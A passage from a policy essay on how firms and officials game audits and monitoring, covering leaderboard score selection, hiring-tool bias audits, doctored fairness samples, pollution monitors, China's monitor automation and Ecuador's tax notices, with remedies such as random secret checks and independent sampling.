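above their true level, where c is about 2.0 for 27 versions and 2.25 for 50. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that this difference is within the margin of error. That is correct, and it is also why choosing the higher score pays. The margins were about 21 points either way, so s was about 11, and the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 22 points.

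Arena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues found a far larger gain in a simulation, but Arena objects that they chose the spread of scores themselves. Their paper also reports the result inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

The part of a score that comes from luck shrinks as new users vote on the released model. LMArena's policy of May 2025 therefore marks a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in if more than 10 versions were in private testing at once (LMArena, 2025). But new votes do not remove a gain from choosing between versions that really differ. When Singh and colleagues submitted two variants of a larger model, one scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine models between them.

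Arena considers this a benefit because the site helps developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the public gets the same model and if winning votes is what matters about it. Arena's policy meets the first condition by listing only publicly available models, which would have kept Meta's experimental version off the leaderboard, but it still allows developers to test several versions privately. Singh and colleagues wanted a published limit on these tests, such as three versions at a time, and permanent publication of every score. According to Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances*, Arena replied publicly that developers can't pick the best score to disclose, because only the released model's score appears. However, a developer that sees all the scores before deciding which model to release can get much the same result.

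The lender could gain even more by repeating the audit. An audit with 400 queries has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a model with a nine-point gap has about a 21% chance of passing a five-point tolerance by luck. If the lender commissions five such audits of the same model, each done honestly with new test cases, and shows the authority only the best result, the chance of a false pass rises to 1 − 0.79⁵, or about 69%.

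### Whose data the auditor uses

Even when an audit covers the right system, its data may not come from the employer's own applicants. Local Law 144 allows employers that use the same tool to pool their records, and Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data in an employer's audit came from that employer. In theory, none of it might have. If there are too few real records, the auditor may use test data instead, as happened in 16% of the audit reports. Some of these audits used scores from a random-number generator, which cannot show how the tool treats applicants.

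Missing information was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and the calculation left those people out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a tool selected s of the a applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x).

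Suppose the tool selected 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and another 20 people were missing from the data. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate was 45/120, or 37.5%, and the ratio was 0.75. On this worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios that the researchers could check might have been below 0.8. The share falls to 28% if the missing people had the same mix of groups as the others. A gap in the data is not a sign of evasion, since many applicants prefer not to state their race, but the Bank of America case shows that a firm's own staff can create such gaps.

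#### Samples built to pass

A firm that chooses the sample can also skew it deliberately. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* tests how far a firm could go without being detected. In its scenario, the auditor computes the impact ratio from a sample of records the firm provides, and a supervisory authority can later compare that sample with the full data. The firm therefore looks for a set of records that reaches a ratio of 0.8 while staying as close as possible to the original data.

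The researchers measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how common each kind of record is in the two sets, and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much the records would have to change for one set to match the other. They simulated firms that picked a favourable mix of real records, swapped some records for other real ones, changed people's recorded group or outcome, or altered their other characteristics. They used seven datasets, six about the American population and one of artificial bank-fraud records, and checked the samples with seven statistical tests based on these two measures and two others.

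The tests easily caught firms that altered people's characteristics, but they were much worse at catching firms that reused real records, either by choosing a favourable mix or by swapping one record for another. On three of the seven datasets, samples made from real records reached a ratio of 0.8 and no test flagged them. The table shows the highest ratio that any method achieved while passing all seven tests, for samples of 10% and 20% of the full data.

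| What the model predicts | True ratio | Best undetected, 10% sample | Best undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income (Adult dataset) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | none |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Residential mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

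For income and travel time, the true ratio was already fairly close to 0.8, so the firm needed only small changes. The fraud data was easy to manipulate because only about 1% of the records had the outcome in question. A 10% sample has 2,000 records, of which about 20 have that outcome, so replacing a few of those 20 changes the ratio a lot.

These figures assume a firm that knows which tests the authority will use and can draw many samples until one passes. No single test was enough to stop such a firm. On three datasets, the tests based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence rejected every sample from some of the methods that altered records, including methods designed to keep the Wasserstein distance small. Using more tests would also flag more honest firms. Each test had a 5% chance of flagging an honest sample, so seven independent tests would flag about 30% of honest firms. The real figure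 would be lower because the tests overlap.

An authority that holds the full data can compute the ratio directly, so these tests are less useful for finding the unfairness than for deciding whether the firm chose its sample to deceive. A firm whose sample passes all of them can defend itself by saying that an ordinary random draw happened to look good. Firms can also shrink the sample from one report to the next, which matters most under continuous monitoring.

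### What the auditor may see

Most employers rent their hiring tools from vendors, and *Null Compliance* notes that neither the employer nor its auditor can usually examine the vendor's training data or the software's inner workings. The city has no power over vendors based elsewhere. Even an honest employer may therefore be unable to give its auditor what a thorough audit needs.

Social media platforms control access more directly, because outside researchers depend on data interfaces that the companies run. Burnat and Davidson cite their own earlier work documenting restrictions at X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta, in which they call the results "audit blind-spots". X ended free access to its interface in 2023. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to see which posts were spreading, and replaced it with one that fewer people could use. The EU's Digital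 Services Act requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included failing to provide this access.

Platforms also have legitimate reasons to restrict access. Facebook paid a $5 billion US penalty in 2019 over its handling of users' privacy, after data on millions of users reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Reddit began charging for large-scale access in 2023, partly because AI companies were using its data for free. Auditors can check a company's reasons by comparing what it refuses researchers with what it gives paying customers. If it sells advertisers detailed figures on an audience but cites privacy when a researcher asks for the same figures, privacy is probably not the real reason.

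### Taking these choices away from the firm

A register of all the AI systems a firm uses makes it harder to leave one out quietly, but it is less useful if nobody checks the entries. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a state audit that criticised New York City for relying on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use. Vendors' customer lists would be a good check on employers, where a regulator can get them. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report says more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the difference doesn't measure evasion, but a regulator could use a customer list to identify which employers to ask.

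The register should also include audits. Gerchick and colleagues saw employers and auditors replace old audits with new ones at the same web address. They recommend that employers submit every audit to a public repository run by the enforcement agency. If firms also had to register each audit before it began, the lender could not commission five audits and show only the most favorable.

The auditor should set the scope from this list and test the version that customers or applicants actually encounter. To do that, the auditor needs the version number and the dates of use. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date of first use in 86% of the audits, although the law requires it. Letting the auditor set the scope does not help much if the firm can pick an auditor who will accept a narrow one.

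Independent sampling is the best answer to doctored data. If the auditor draws records at random from the full database, the firm can't select favourable ones, and the auditor doesn't have to rely on statistical tests to detect such selection. But the auditor has to confirm that the database includes everyone, even people who abandoned their application or whose group is unknown. A larger sample also helps. Doubling it lowered the best undetected ratio on every dataset in the table, though only slightly for employment.

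Firms should also have to give a written reason for everything they leave out. If employers in New York had to state which tools they use and how much weight the scores carry, the agency could start to separate employers that broke the law from those the law didn't cover. This would burden many employers that use no such tools, so the city might limit the duty to larger ones. The lender could give each reason in a single sentence, such as "the marketing tool's output is not used in credit decisions", which the auditor can check against the credit model's inputs. If the lender gives the national authority a false reason, it risks the fine for misleading information, even if the scope of the high-risk category is uncertain.

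## Choosing when and what to report under continuous monitoring

A firm has one chance to influence the scope of a single audit, but under continuous monitoring it gets a new chance with each report. It reports every few months, and the auditor checks only some of the reports. The firm can put off bad news until the next report, shrink its sample in a bad quarter, or switch to a more flattering definition. After a few rounds, it may also have worked out when the auditor tends to check. An auditor who looks at each report separately may find nothing odd.

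### A simulated firm with twelve reports

Burnat and Davidson wrote a simulator to compare ways of auditing such a firm. Each run has 12 rounds, representing six years of half-yearly reports. In every round, the firm reports a fairness score between 0 and 1, where higher is better, and the number of cases used to calculate it. The true score changes slightly at random each round, and the auditor learns the true score only in the rounds it checks.

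The simulated firm follows one of five strategies:

- It reports the score from two rounds earlier, which delays bad news by a year.
- It adds 0.05 to every score, like a firm that has settled on a flattering definition.
- It calculates five versions of the score and reports the highest.
- Whenever the true score is below 0.40, it cuts its sample from 1,000 cases to 100 and adds 0.05.
- It adds 0.05 only in rounds that it knows the auditor will not check.

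The auditor also has five policies. It can check only the sixth round, every third round, or four random rounds. It can check every third round and reject any report based on fewer than 500 cases. Or it can plan to check the fifth and ninth rounds, but switch to checking every round once it finds a gap of more than 0.04.

In a round that it checks, the auditor flags the report if

|reported − true| > ε + z√(p(1 − p)/n)

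Here p is the reported score, n is the number of cases, and ε is any extra tolerance the rules allow, which is zero in the main tests. The square root is the typical size of the sampling error. With z set to 1.96, the auditor wrongly flags an honest report about 5% of the time.

### The sample-size loophole

For a reported score of 0.5 based on 1,000 cases, the threshold is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or 0.031, so a firm that has added 0.05 to its score exceeds it. With 100 cases, the threshold rises to 0.098 and the same addition passes. An addition of 0.05 exceeds the threshold only when the score is based on more than about 384 cases.

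Suppose the lender must report its approval rate for applicants from one group. The true rate is 45%, but it reports 50%. If the report covers 1,000 applicants, the auditor allows an error of 3.1 percentage points and flags the report. If the lender leaves out everyone who applied through a partner's website, saying their records arrived late, and reports on the remaining 100, the auditor allows 9.8 points and the report passes. The wider allowance is reasonable, since a sample of 100 can easily be off by five points by chance. But because the lender chooses the sample size, it can increase the error the auditor allows.

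Burnat and Davidson measure harm as the number of people affected times the size of the misstatement. They separately count people in the reports that nobody checked and people the firm left out of its reports. When the firm adds 0.05 to full samples and the auditor checks every third round, the harm is 400 for people in the reports and zero for people left out. When the firm shrinks its samples, the figures are 39 and 534. They warn against adding the two figures together because each covers a different group. A regulator who looked only at people in the reports would think the harm had fallen by 90%.

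### Two repairs that each fix one failure

An auditor with a fixed timetable can fail to catch the firm because it does not check the rounds in which the firm misreports, or because the evidence in the rounds it does check is too weak. More frequent checks can help only with the first problem, and larger samples only with the second. The table shows when the auditor first catches the firm under three of the policies.

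| What the firm does | Check every third round | Same, with a 500-case minimum | Escalate after suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.05 to every report | Round 3 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
| Adds 0.05 and shrinks the sample | Never | Round 3 | Never |
| Adds 0.05 only in unchecked rounds | Never | Never | Never |

The minimum sample exposes the firm that shrinks its sample, but it would also flag every honest firm with fewer than 500 cases. Escalation halves the harm from the firm that always adds 0.05, from 400 to 200, because the auditor checks every round after the first discovery. It does very little against the firm that shrinks its sample. According to the paper's appendix, the auditor notices that firm's gap of 0.05 in round 5 and checks all the remaining rounds, but clears the firm every time because the sample is too small to prove anything. This contradicts the main text, which attributes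 the poor result to the gap never arousing suspicion.

Escalation can even increase harm. Against the firm that misreports only between checks, the harm is 500 with escalation and 400 with checks every third round. The escalating auditor held checks back until it had grounds for suspicion, which it never got, so it made only two checks instead of four.

An auditor could make up for small samples by combining evidence from several rounds. If the lender reports on 100 different applicants each time and always adds five points, twelve checked reports contain 1,200 cases, and the threshold for their average is 0.028. With only four reports, the threshold is 0.049, just low enough to flag the lender. Burnat and Davidson leave methods for combining evidence across rounds to later work. These methods would not help against a firm that shrinks its sample in one bad quarter and reports honestly for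 the rest of the year.

The other two strategies matter less in the simulation. A firm that reports old scores gains almost nothing on average, because the true score is as likely to rise as to fall. If its system were getting steadily worse, every report would overstate its current score. A firm that reports the best of five scores raises its reported score by about 0.045 on average, and an auditor who checks every third round usually catches it at the first or second check. Without a correction for the number of checks, an honest firm has a 17% to 20% chance of at least one false alarm over four checks. The correction cuts this to 6.5% or less, but the auditor then takes about a round and a half longer to catch the firm that picks its best score.

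### Known and secret dates

In the main tests, the firm knew all the planned audit dates from the start, even those drawn at random. A firm that misreported only between audits was therefore never caught under any policy. Burnat and Davidson expect that such a firm could not be sure of escaping if the dates were secret, but they leave testing this to later work.

Keeping the check dates secret helps more when the firm misreports often. Suppose the firm misreports in eight of the twelve rounds and the auditor secretly checks four. The firm escapes only if all four checks fall on its four honest rounds, and the chance of that is 1 in 495. A firm that misreports in three rounds escapes about one time in four, and a firm that misreports once escapes two times in three. Secret dates therefore work well against habitual misreporting but much less well against a firm that hides a single terrible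 quarter.

A fixed number of secret checks also has a weakness, because a lender that knows the auditor makes four checks can safely misreport for the rest of the period after the fourth. The auditor can prevent this by deciding at random in every round whether to check, with a one-in-three chance. The average number of checks stays the same, but the lender never knows that it is safe from another one.

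The benchmark can show which policies could catch which strategies, but not how real firms behave. Its data are synthetic, although Burnat and Davidson based some of the settings on published audits of the database in which platforms record their moderation decisions under the EU's Digital Services Act. They chose the sample sizes so that shrinking the sample would work. With a minimum of 500 cases instead of 100, the threshold would be 0.044 and shrinking it would fail. An extra tolerance of 0.05 would let the same misstatement through even with full samples. The simulated firm also has no profits or fines to weigh and does not change its behaviour when it is caught, so the benchmark cannot show whether any policy would deter a firm.

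### Air monitors that run on known days

Air pollution monitoring provides better evidence of what happens when inspection dates are public. Many American stations measure particulate matter (fine dust, soot and droplets) on only one day in six, because staff must collect the filters and analyse them in a laboratory. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes each year's dates in advance. If the readings show that a county exceeds the legal limits, its factories face stricter rules and the state can lose federal money for roads.

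Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements of haze to estimate pollution on the five unmonitored days at 1,193 stations from 2001 to 2013. On average, particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends.

Several checks make weather an unlikely explanation. Zou found no such gap near stations that measure every day, or near more than 800 stations that mostly follow the same calendar but measure toxic pollutants with no air-quality limit. Near 490 stations that eventually closed, the gap was 2.1% while they operated and disappeared afterwards, because the air got worse on the former monitoring days and changed little on other days. Polluters had apparently been cutting emissions on monitored days instead of moving them to other days.

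The gap depended on a county's recent readings. It was over 7% when the previous month's readings had been above the annual limit, and close to zero after a month of clean air. A firm under continuous monitoring may likewise report honestly for years and start to misreport only when it is about to fail, so an auditor should aim more of its secret checks at firms that are close to the limit.

It is less clear who was responsible. The EPA judges whole counties, so a single factory has little to gain from cutting back alone, and Zou suspects that local governments coordinated the cuts. On monitored days, cities were 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy. This is consistent with coordination, but the increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings, too few to explain the whole gap.

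More frequent monitoring seems to help. At stations that measured one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically insignificant, although Zou did find a clear gap at those far from any daily monitor. However, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026), a later report by the EPA's inspector general found that soot increased by 9% when one-day-in-three stations were offline, and that nearly 36% of the stations that do not run daily had worse air on average when offline. The 36% figure means little unless it counts only clear differences, since about half of all stations would have slightly dirtier air when offline by chance alone.

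Daily monitoring is not very expensive. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a station costs about $41,000 a year if it measures daily and $21,000 if it measures one day in six. Zou calculates that the part-time schedule saves about $12 million a year nationwide. Keeping the dates secret would cost even less in equipment, but the staff who change the filters would have to know them, and they work for state and local agencies, which also have a reason to avoid bad readings. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) criticised the published schedule because it lets polluters time their peak emissions for days when a station is offline.

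Polluters may react more strongly when they know inspectors will be away for weeks. Energy Central's *Coal pollution rose in last shutdown as EPA inspections stopped* summarises a study of nearly 200 American coal plants during the government shutdown of 2018–19. The plants' particle pollution rose by 15% to 19%, and Neha Khanna, one of the researchers, thinks companies switched off costly filtering equipment.

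The lender's past decisions are still on file, whereas last month's air can no longer be measured. The auditor can therefore wait until the lender has submitted its report and then decide at random whether to check it. This leaves no advance schedule to leak, but the lender must not be able to alter the old files before the auditor sees them.

### Monitors that stop at convenient moments

Polluters can't plan around the sampling days of a monitor that runs every day, but its operator can still switch it off. American rules typically let a monitor miss up to a quarter of its scheduled readings in each three-month period, and regulators ignore the missing days. Suppose the limit is an average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and in a 90-day period the air averages 12 on 70 days and 30 on the other 20. The true average is 16, which is over the limit, but if the monitor is off for those 20 days,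 it reports an average of 12.

In September 2013, officials in New Jersey closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing days of traffic jams. A pollution monitor in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in ten years. The EPA blamed a fault. The outage had started three days before the lanes closed, so the incident alone is weak evidence for or against a deliberate shutdown.

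*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether monitors were more likely to be off during pollution alerts, since a local government that issues an alert expects bad air that day. The Jersey City monitor normally produced 88% of its scheduled readings, but that figure was 28 percentage points lower on 21 alert days between 2007 and 2014.

The researchers then ran the test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. About 68 would look suspicious by chance at the usual 5% level, so they compared each monitor's record with results from randomly chosen fake alert dates and corrected for the number of tests. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Monitors in counties already in breach of the air-quality limits were 64% more likely to be suspicious than monitors elsewhere in the same state.

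EPA staff suggested to Mu and colleagues that agencies may have an innocent reason for taking monitors offline, such as maintenance to prepare them for a pollution episode. The researchers reply that monitors undergoing this maintenance would still have missed the peaks. The average is wrong whatever the motive, though the motive matters when the regulator decides whether to punish someone.

Regulators would do better to fill each missing day with an estimate. Readings from monitors within 20 miles could fill 38.6% of the missing days, and a model using satellite data could fill all of them. At the suspicious monitors, the estimates were above 15 micrograms on 23% of the missing days. If regulators used such estimates, a local government would gain very little by switching off a monitor on a high-pollution day. Paul Bergstrand of the EPA inspector general's office said in Federal News Network's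 *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026) that the agency has the tools for this kind of check. In 2022 it used them on missing data from 2002 to 2018.

A lender that loses a month of logs to a system upgrade leaves the same kind of gap as a switched-off pollution monitor. The auditor can compare the dates of such losses with the lender's internal warnings about its model, as Mu and colleagues compared monitor shutdowns with pollution alerts. Five losses that coincide with warnings would be hard to explain as bad luck, though one might be.

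### What changed when China automated its monitors

Chinese city officials used to collect their own air quality readings and send them to the central government, which considered them when deciding promotions. Nobody checked the data on the way, so officials could leave out very polluted hours or write down lower numbers. From 2012, the central government connected the monitoring stations to a system that sends every reading to Beijing and the public in real time.

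Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from just before and just after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. They focused on PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, because the stations kept the same PM10 instruments. Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after the switch. Satellite measurements showed no change in air pollution. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced these results and found that they held under different ways of controlling for weather.

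Of the 74 cities with enough data for a separate estimate, 33 had a statistically clear jump. Greenstone and colleagues found that underreporting was more common in poorer and more polluted cities.

The new system also required more data. A daily average now needed 20 hours of readings instead of 12, and an annual average needed 324 days instead of 60. Under the old rule, a city could in principle have based its annual figure on its 60 cleanest days. The researchers found that the new minimums alone could not explain the jump. The system also raises an alert when neighbouring stations report conflicting readings. Real-time reporting and these alerts began at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

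China sets its minimum as a share of the period, about 89% of the year, and AI auditors could similarly require every report to cover at least 90% of a firm's cases. Unlike a minimum of 500 cases, this rule would not penalize small honest firms. A lender with 120 applicants could comply by reporting on 108 of them, while a lender with 1,000 applicants could no longer report on only 100. Small lenders' figures would still be imprecise, so the auditor would have to combine several of their reports.

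### How cities adapted to automation

Once cities could no longer edit the readings, some cleaned the air around the monitors. HKUST's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025) describes a study that found 121 official documents from 72 cities planning measures near monitors, such as dust suppression and limits on coal and traffic. Satellite data showed a 10.1% fall in the probability of industrial activity within three kilometres of a monitor, relative to areas without one. The air near monitors also became more humid, as it would if trucks were spraying water there. People nearby may well have benefited, but the readings became a poorer guide to the air in the rest of the city. Meta's clean-up of the ads that regulators searched for likewise made the search results a poorer guide to the rest of its ads.

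Other officials interfered with the equipment. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) recounts a case in Xi'an where officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers and took it out when the readings became implausibly low. In 2016 the central government took the stations away from the cities and hired six companies to run them.

The cities then began giving those companies other work. Before the reform, a city and a company that did business at some point had a 12.5% chance of a contract in any quarter. After the reform, that chance rose by 16.6 percentage points more for the company that ran the city's monitors than for the other five. After such a contract, the pollution reported by the city's stations fell by between 3.3% and 5%, while satellite measurements did not change significantly. The increase in contracts came mainly from cities whose leaders were still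 young enough for promotion. Fisman and colleagues conclude that the companies were returning a favour, although their data do not show how anyone lowered the readings.

Automation therefore replaced a large, crude distortion with a smaller one. Researchers could measure both because they had satellite records that no city official could edit. The lender's auditor needs a similar record, and in countries where lenders consult a credit bureau, the bureau's log of credit checks could serve well. It shows roughly how many people applied each month. If the bureau logged 1,000 checks in a quarter and the lender's report covers 100 applicants, the lender has to account for the other 900.

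## Moving misreporting past automated tax checks

Tax authorities have long compared reports with records that someone else keeps, as the lender's auditor could do with a credit bureau's log. Employers report wages, banks report interest, and a business that wants to deduct a purchase names the supplier. Computers at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) compare such records with tax returns. If the amounts differ, the agency may write to the taxpayer and propose a correction, as vLex's *The Nuts And Bolts Of Deficiency Cases* explains.

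*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) notes that most Americans report their wages accurately because they expect the IRS to notice and pursue any difference from what their employers report. A business is harder to check because it pays tax on its profit, and third parties see only part of its sales and costs. The paper studies what happened when Ecuador began checking firms' reported revenue against third-party records on a large scale.

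### Ecuador's notices to firms

Ecuadorian firms that deduct a purchase have to name the supplier and the amount. The tax authority can add up these entries to get a minimum for each supplier's sales. It also has card payments, customs data and bank records, but cash sales to consumers mostly leave no trace. In 24% of the returns for 2009 and 2010, firms reported less revenue than these records showed.

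In 2011 and 2012 the authority emailed almost 8,000 notices about firms' past returns. In the first round it wrote that it had found more revenue than the firm had reported, without naming the amount, and asked for an amended return within ten business days. In the next two rounds it added a table with both totals, for instance $255,300 by its own calculation and $190,500 on the firm's return. The sales and purchases had already taken place, so firms could change only what they reported.

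| | 2008 returns | 2009 returns | 2010 returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices sent | 3,136 | 2,221 | 2,636 |
| Notice named the amount | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notified firms that amended | 19% | 11% | 16% |
| Amending firms that matched the authority's figure exactly | 6% | 39% | 35% |
| Revenue added per dollar of discrepancy | $0.36 | $0.92 | $0.93 |
| Costs added per dollar of added revenue | $0.94 | $1.03 | $0.99 |

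The last two rows cover only firms that raised their revenue.

Most firms did nothing. Some never got the email. The others had little to fear, because the authority could prosecute a firm for not amending only if it had delivered a written notice by hand, and it had used email instead to save money. Firms with large discrepancies were about as likely to reply as firms with small ones. In American audits by mail, by contrast, a taxpayer who does not reply generally loses the claimed item (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, 2024).

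Firms that knew the authority's figure raised their reported revenue almost to match it, while firms that had to guess admitted only about a third of the discrepancy. Since the authority's figure was a minimum, many firms in all three rounds were probably still hiding revenue after amending their returns.

Over the three rounds, firms that amended their returns to add revenue also added 96 cents of costs in the same return for each added dollar of revenue. For each dollar of discrepancy that the authority named, taxable profit rose by only (1 − 0.96) × 0.93, or about 3.7 cents. The average amending firm added $86,036 of revenue and $80,184 of costs, and owed $1,851 more tax.

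The notices brought in about $2 million in total. If every firm in the last two rounds had accepted the authority's figure and changed nothing else, the notices would have brought in $193 million. Firms that replied accounted for only about $23 million of that, so the authority lost far more from firms not replying than from firms reporting higher costs. But if the other firms had replied and raised their reported costs in the same way, the authority would still not have collected most of the $193 million.

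#### Were the added costs false?

Carrillo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the costs firms added after the notices were probably fake. Carelessness seems an unlikely explanation for the original returns, since 28% of the notified firms had reported no revenue at all and over half of the discrepancies were larger than $50,000. If firms had forgotten part of their business, the forgotten part would probably have been more profitable in firms that were more profitable overall, but the researchers found no such relationship. Firms also favoured costs that are hard to verify, and the item they changed most often was "Other Administrative Costs".

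A firm can understate its profit without inventing any costs. The authority's staff said they choose audits largely by a firm's profit as a share of its revenue, and many owners and accountants said they watch this figure closely. Suppose a firm has revenue of $1 million and costs of $800,000, a profit rate of 20%. It can keep the same rate and hide $180,000 of profit by reporting revenue of $100,000 and costs of $80,000. If the authority then finds revenue of $400,000, the firm can add $300,000 of revenue and $288,000 of real costs that it had left out, with genuine receipts for all of them. It now declares a profit of $32,000 instead of $200,000. An auditor who checked the new receipts would find nothing wrong with them, although the profit rate of 8% might look low.

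There is some evidence that firms use this tactic. In 26% of returns, firms reported lower costs than third parties had recorded. Most of these firms owed no tax and had little reason to list every cost, but 5% of returns from firms that did owe tax also reported lower costs than third parties had recorded.

Once their revenue was checked, firms had moved their misreporting to costs. Carrillo and colleagues cite similar behaviour elsewhere, such as in the Philippines, where importers responded to a crackdown on one way of avoiding customs duty by switching to another. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that governments allow only deductions that are easy to verify, or aim their audits at the lines that matching cannot check. Limiting deductions would also tax honest firms on money they had spent but could not easily verify.

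#### The lender's version

The lender could use the same method on its fairness report. Suppose 500 people from each group applied, and it approved 300 from one group and 255 from the other, or 60% and 51%. The auditor can check the total of 1,000 applicants against the credit bureau's log. If the lender records 37 of the 245 people it rejected in the second group as having withdrawn, the total still matches. But that group's reported approval rate rises to 55.1% (255 of 463), which narrows the gap from nine points to just under five.

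After making a firm correct one figure, an auditor should therefore check how the result changes. If the lender adds hundreds of missing applicants and the gap hardly changes, the auditor should find out how the lender recorded the extra rejections and call some of the applicants it listed as withdrawn.

### Tills that delete sales

Businesses that hide sales usually hide cash sales, because banks keep records of card payments. An inspector can compare the declared sales with the till's own record, but some tills have software that deletes sales. *Electronic Sales Suppression* (OECD, 2013) describes both "phantomware", a hidden function in the till's own program, and "zappers", separate programs usually kept on a USB stick or similar device. According to Regfollower's summary of the report, the till works normally during the business day. The owner deletes sales later, leaving a record that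 looks complete to the inspector. The OECD (2013) cites an estimate that Canadian restaurants alone could hide $2.4 billion of sales in a year.

Many governments now require certified tills, or a sealed device attached to the till. The device records each sale as it happens, and in some countries sends it straight to the tax authority, so that deleting a sale afterwards leaves a gap. The OECD published results from three places in 2017, in a notice that the Brazilian tax institute IBET (2017) reposted:

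- Rwanda collected 20% more value-added tax (VAT) on sales.
- Quebec recovered about €822 million in tax from restaurants.
- Hungary's VAT revenue rose by 15% in the sectors that had to use the new tills.

The OECD report behind these figures draws on 21 countries and also describes a deterrent effect. But tax revenue can rise after a reform because the economy grew or inspectors visited more shops, so the figures are weaker evidence than the Ecuadorian study, which followed individual firms. Higher VAT on sales is also weak evidence of what happened to reported costs.

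A secure till records only the sales that somebody enters, so owners can still take cash without ringing up the sale, or use a second till that the tax authority doesn't know about. Some governments enter customers' receipts in a lottery so that customers will insist on getting a receipt.

Electronic invoicing extends the checks to sales between businesses. The seller sends each invoice to the tax authority at the time of sale or soon after, so the authority has a record of the buyer's costs as well as the seller's revenue. This closes part of the gap that Ecuadorian firms exploited. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated that Peruvian firms reported over 5% more sales, purchases and value added in their first year of electronic invoicing.

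Firms usually get around invoice matching with false invoices. A company that exists mainly on paper issues a formally valid invoice for goods that nobody delivered, and the buyer deducts the cost. The two records match because both parties are lying. Matching works when the parties have opposing interests, as when a seller wants to report a low price and the buyer a high one. A lender and the vendor of its credit model both want the model to pass, so the vendor's confirmation of the lender's figures is much weaker evidence for an auditor than an applicant's letter.

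### Watching the refund change

Tax software for individuals often shows the expected refund while the user is still filling in the return. Someone can enter a donation of $200, look at the refund, and try $400. Little direct evidence exists on how many people do this, but there is some on how the balance affects what they report. The economist Alex Rees-Jones analysed American returns from 1979 to 1990 and estimated that people who would have owed money at the deadline reduced their tax by about $34 more than people who were due a refund. Most of them had no software, so the effect doesn't require a running total, though seeing one may make it easier for people to adjust what they report.

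Figures that the tax authority fills in for taxpayers also affect compliance. *The Effects of Prefilled Tax Returns on Taxpayer Compliance* describes two online experiments in which prefilled returns seemed to remove the difference in honesty between people who owed money and people who expected a refund. But prefilled returns that left out undocumented income, such as cash tips, made people less honest overall. When the returns included an estimate of that income, people were more honest than those who filled in the whole return themselves. Fonseca and Grimshaw, in *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?*, tested real taxpayers and found that compliance fell significantly when the prefilled figures were too low. Taxpayers probably take a low figure as a sign that the authority doesn't know about the rest. Ecuadorian firms likewise rarely admitted more than the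 amount in the notice.

This is not evidence of fraud by firms. Someone who raises their reported donations after seeing the refund may have remembered another donation, and $34 is a small sum. The Ecuadorian firms adjusted their accounts by tens of thousands of dollars, and many paid an accountant to do it.

If a tool shows a lender's staff a compliance score while they write the technical file, they can reword each answer until the score is high enough. Honest employees may do this as readily as dishonest ones. The tool could point out missing answers immediately but withhold the score until the lender submits the file.

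### Secret scores

Matching can't show which unmatched deductions are false, so the tax authority has to choose some returns for a full audit. The IRS gives every individual return, and some corporate ones, a score called DIF. It developed the formula from surveys of how well taxpayers comply, and keeps it secret because a taxpayer who knew it could adjust a return until the score was low. Secrecy has limits, though. In Ecuador, accountants had worked out that the profit rate mattered.

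The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court's decision in *Long v. IRS* (1984) shows how the law came to protect the formula. The IRS had refused Susan and Philip Long's Freedom of Information Act request for the survey data because someone might use the data to reconstruct the formula. In 1981, while the dispute was still in the courts, Congress amended *26 USC 6103* so that the agency need not disclose its selection standards, or the data behind them, if it determines that disclosure would "seriously impair" enforcement. The court held that judges must decide for themselves whether disclosure would do so, although they should give weight to the agency's view. The IRS has the burden of proof, and a judge can read the documents in private.

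That condition is easy to overlook. In an email of legal advice, the IRS (2019) said it would withhold a taxpayer's DIF score even in litigation, and quoted the statute only up to the condition.

#### What secrecy can hide

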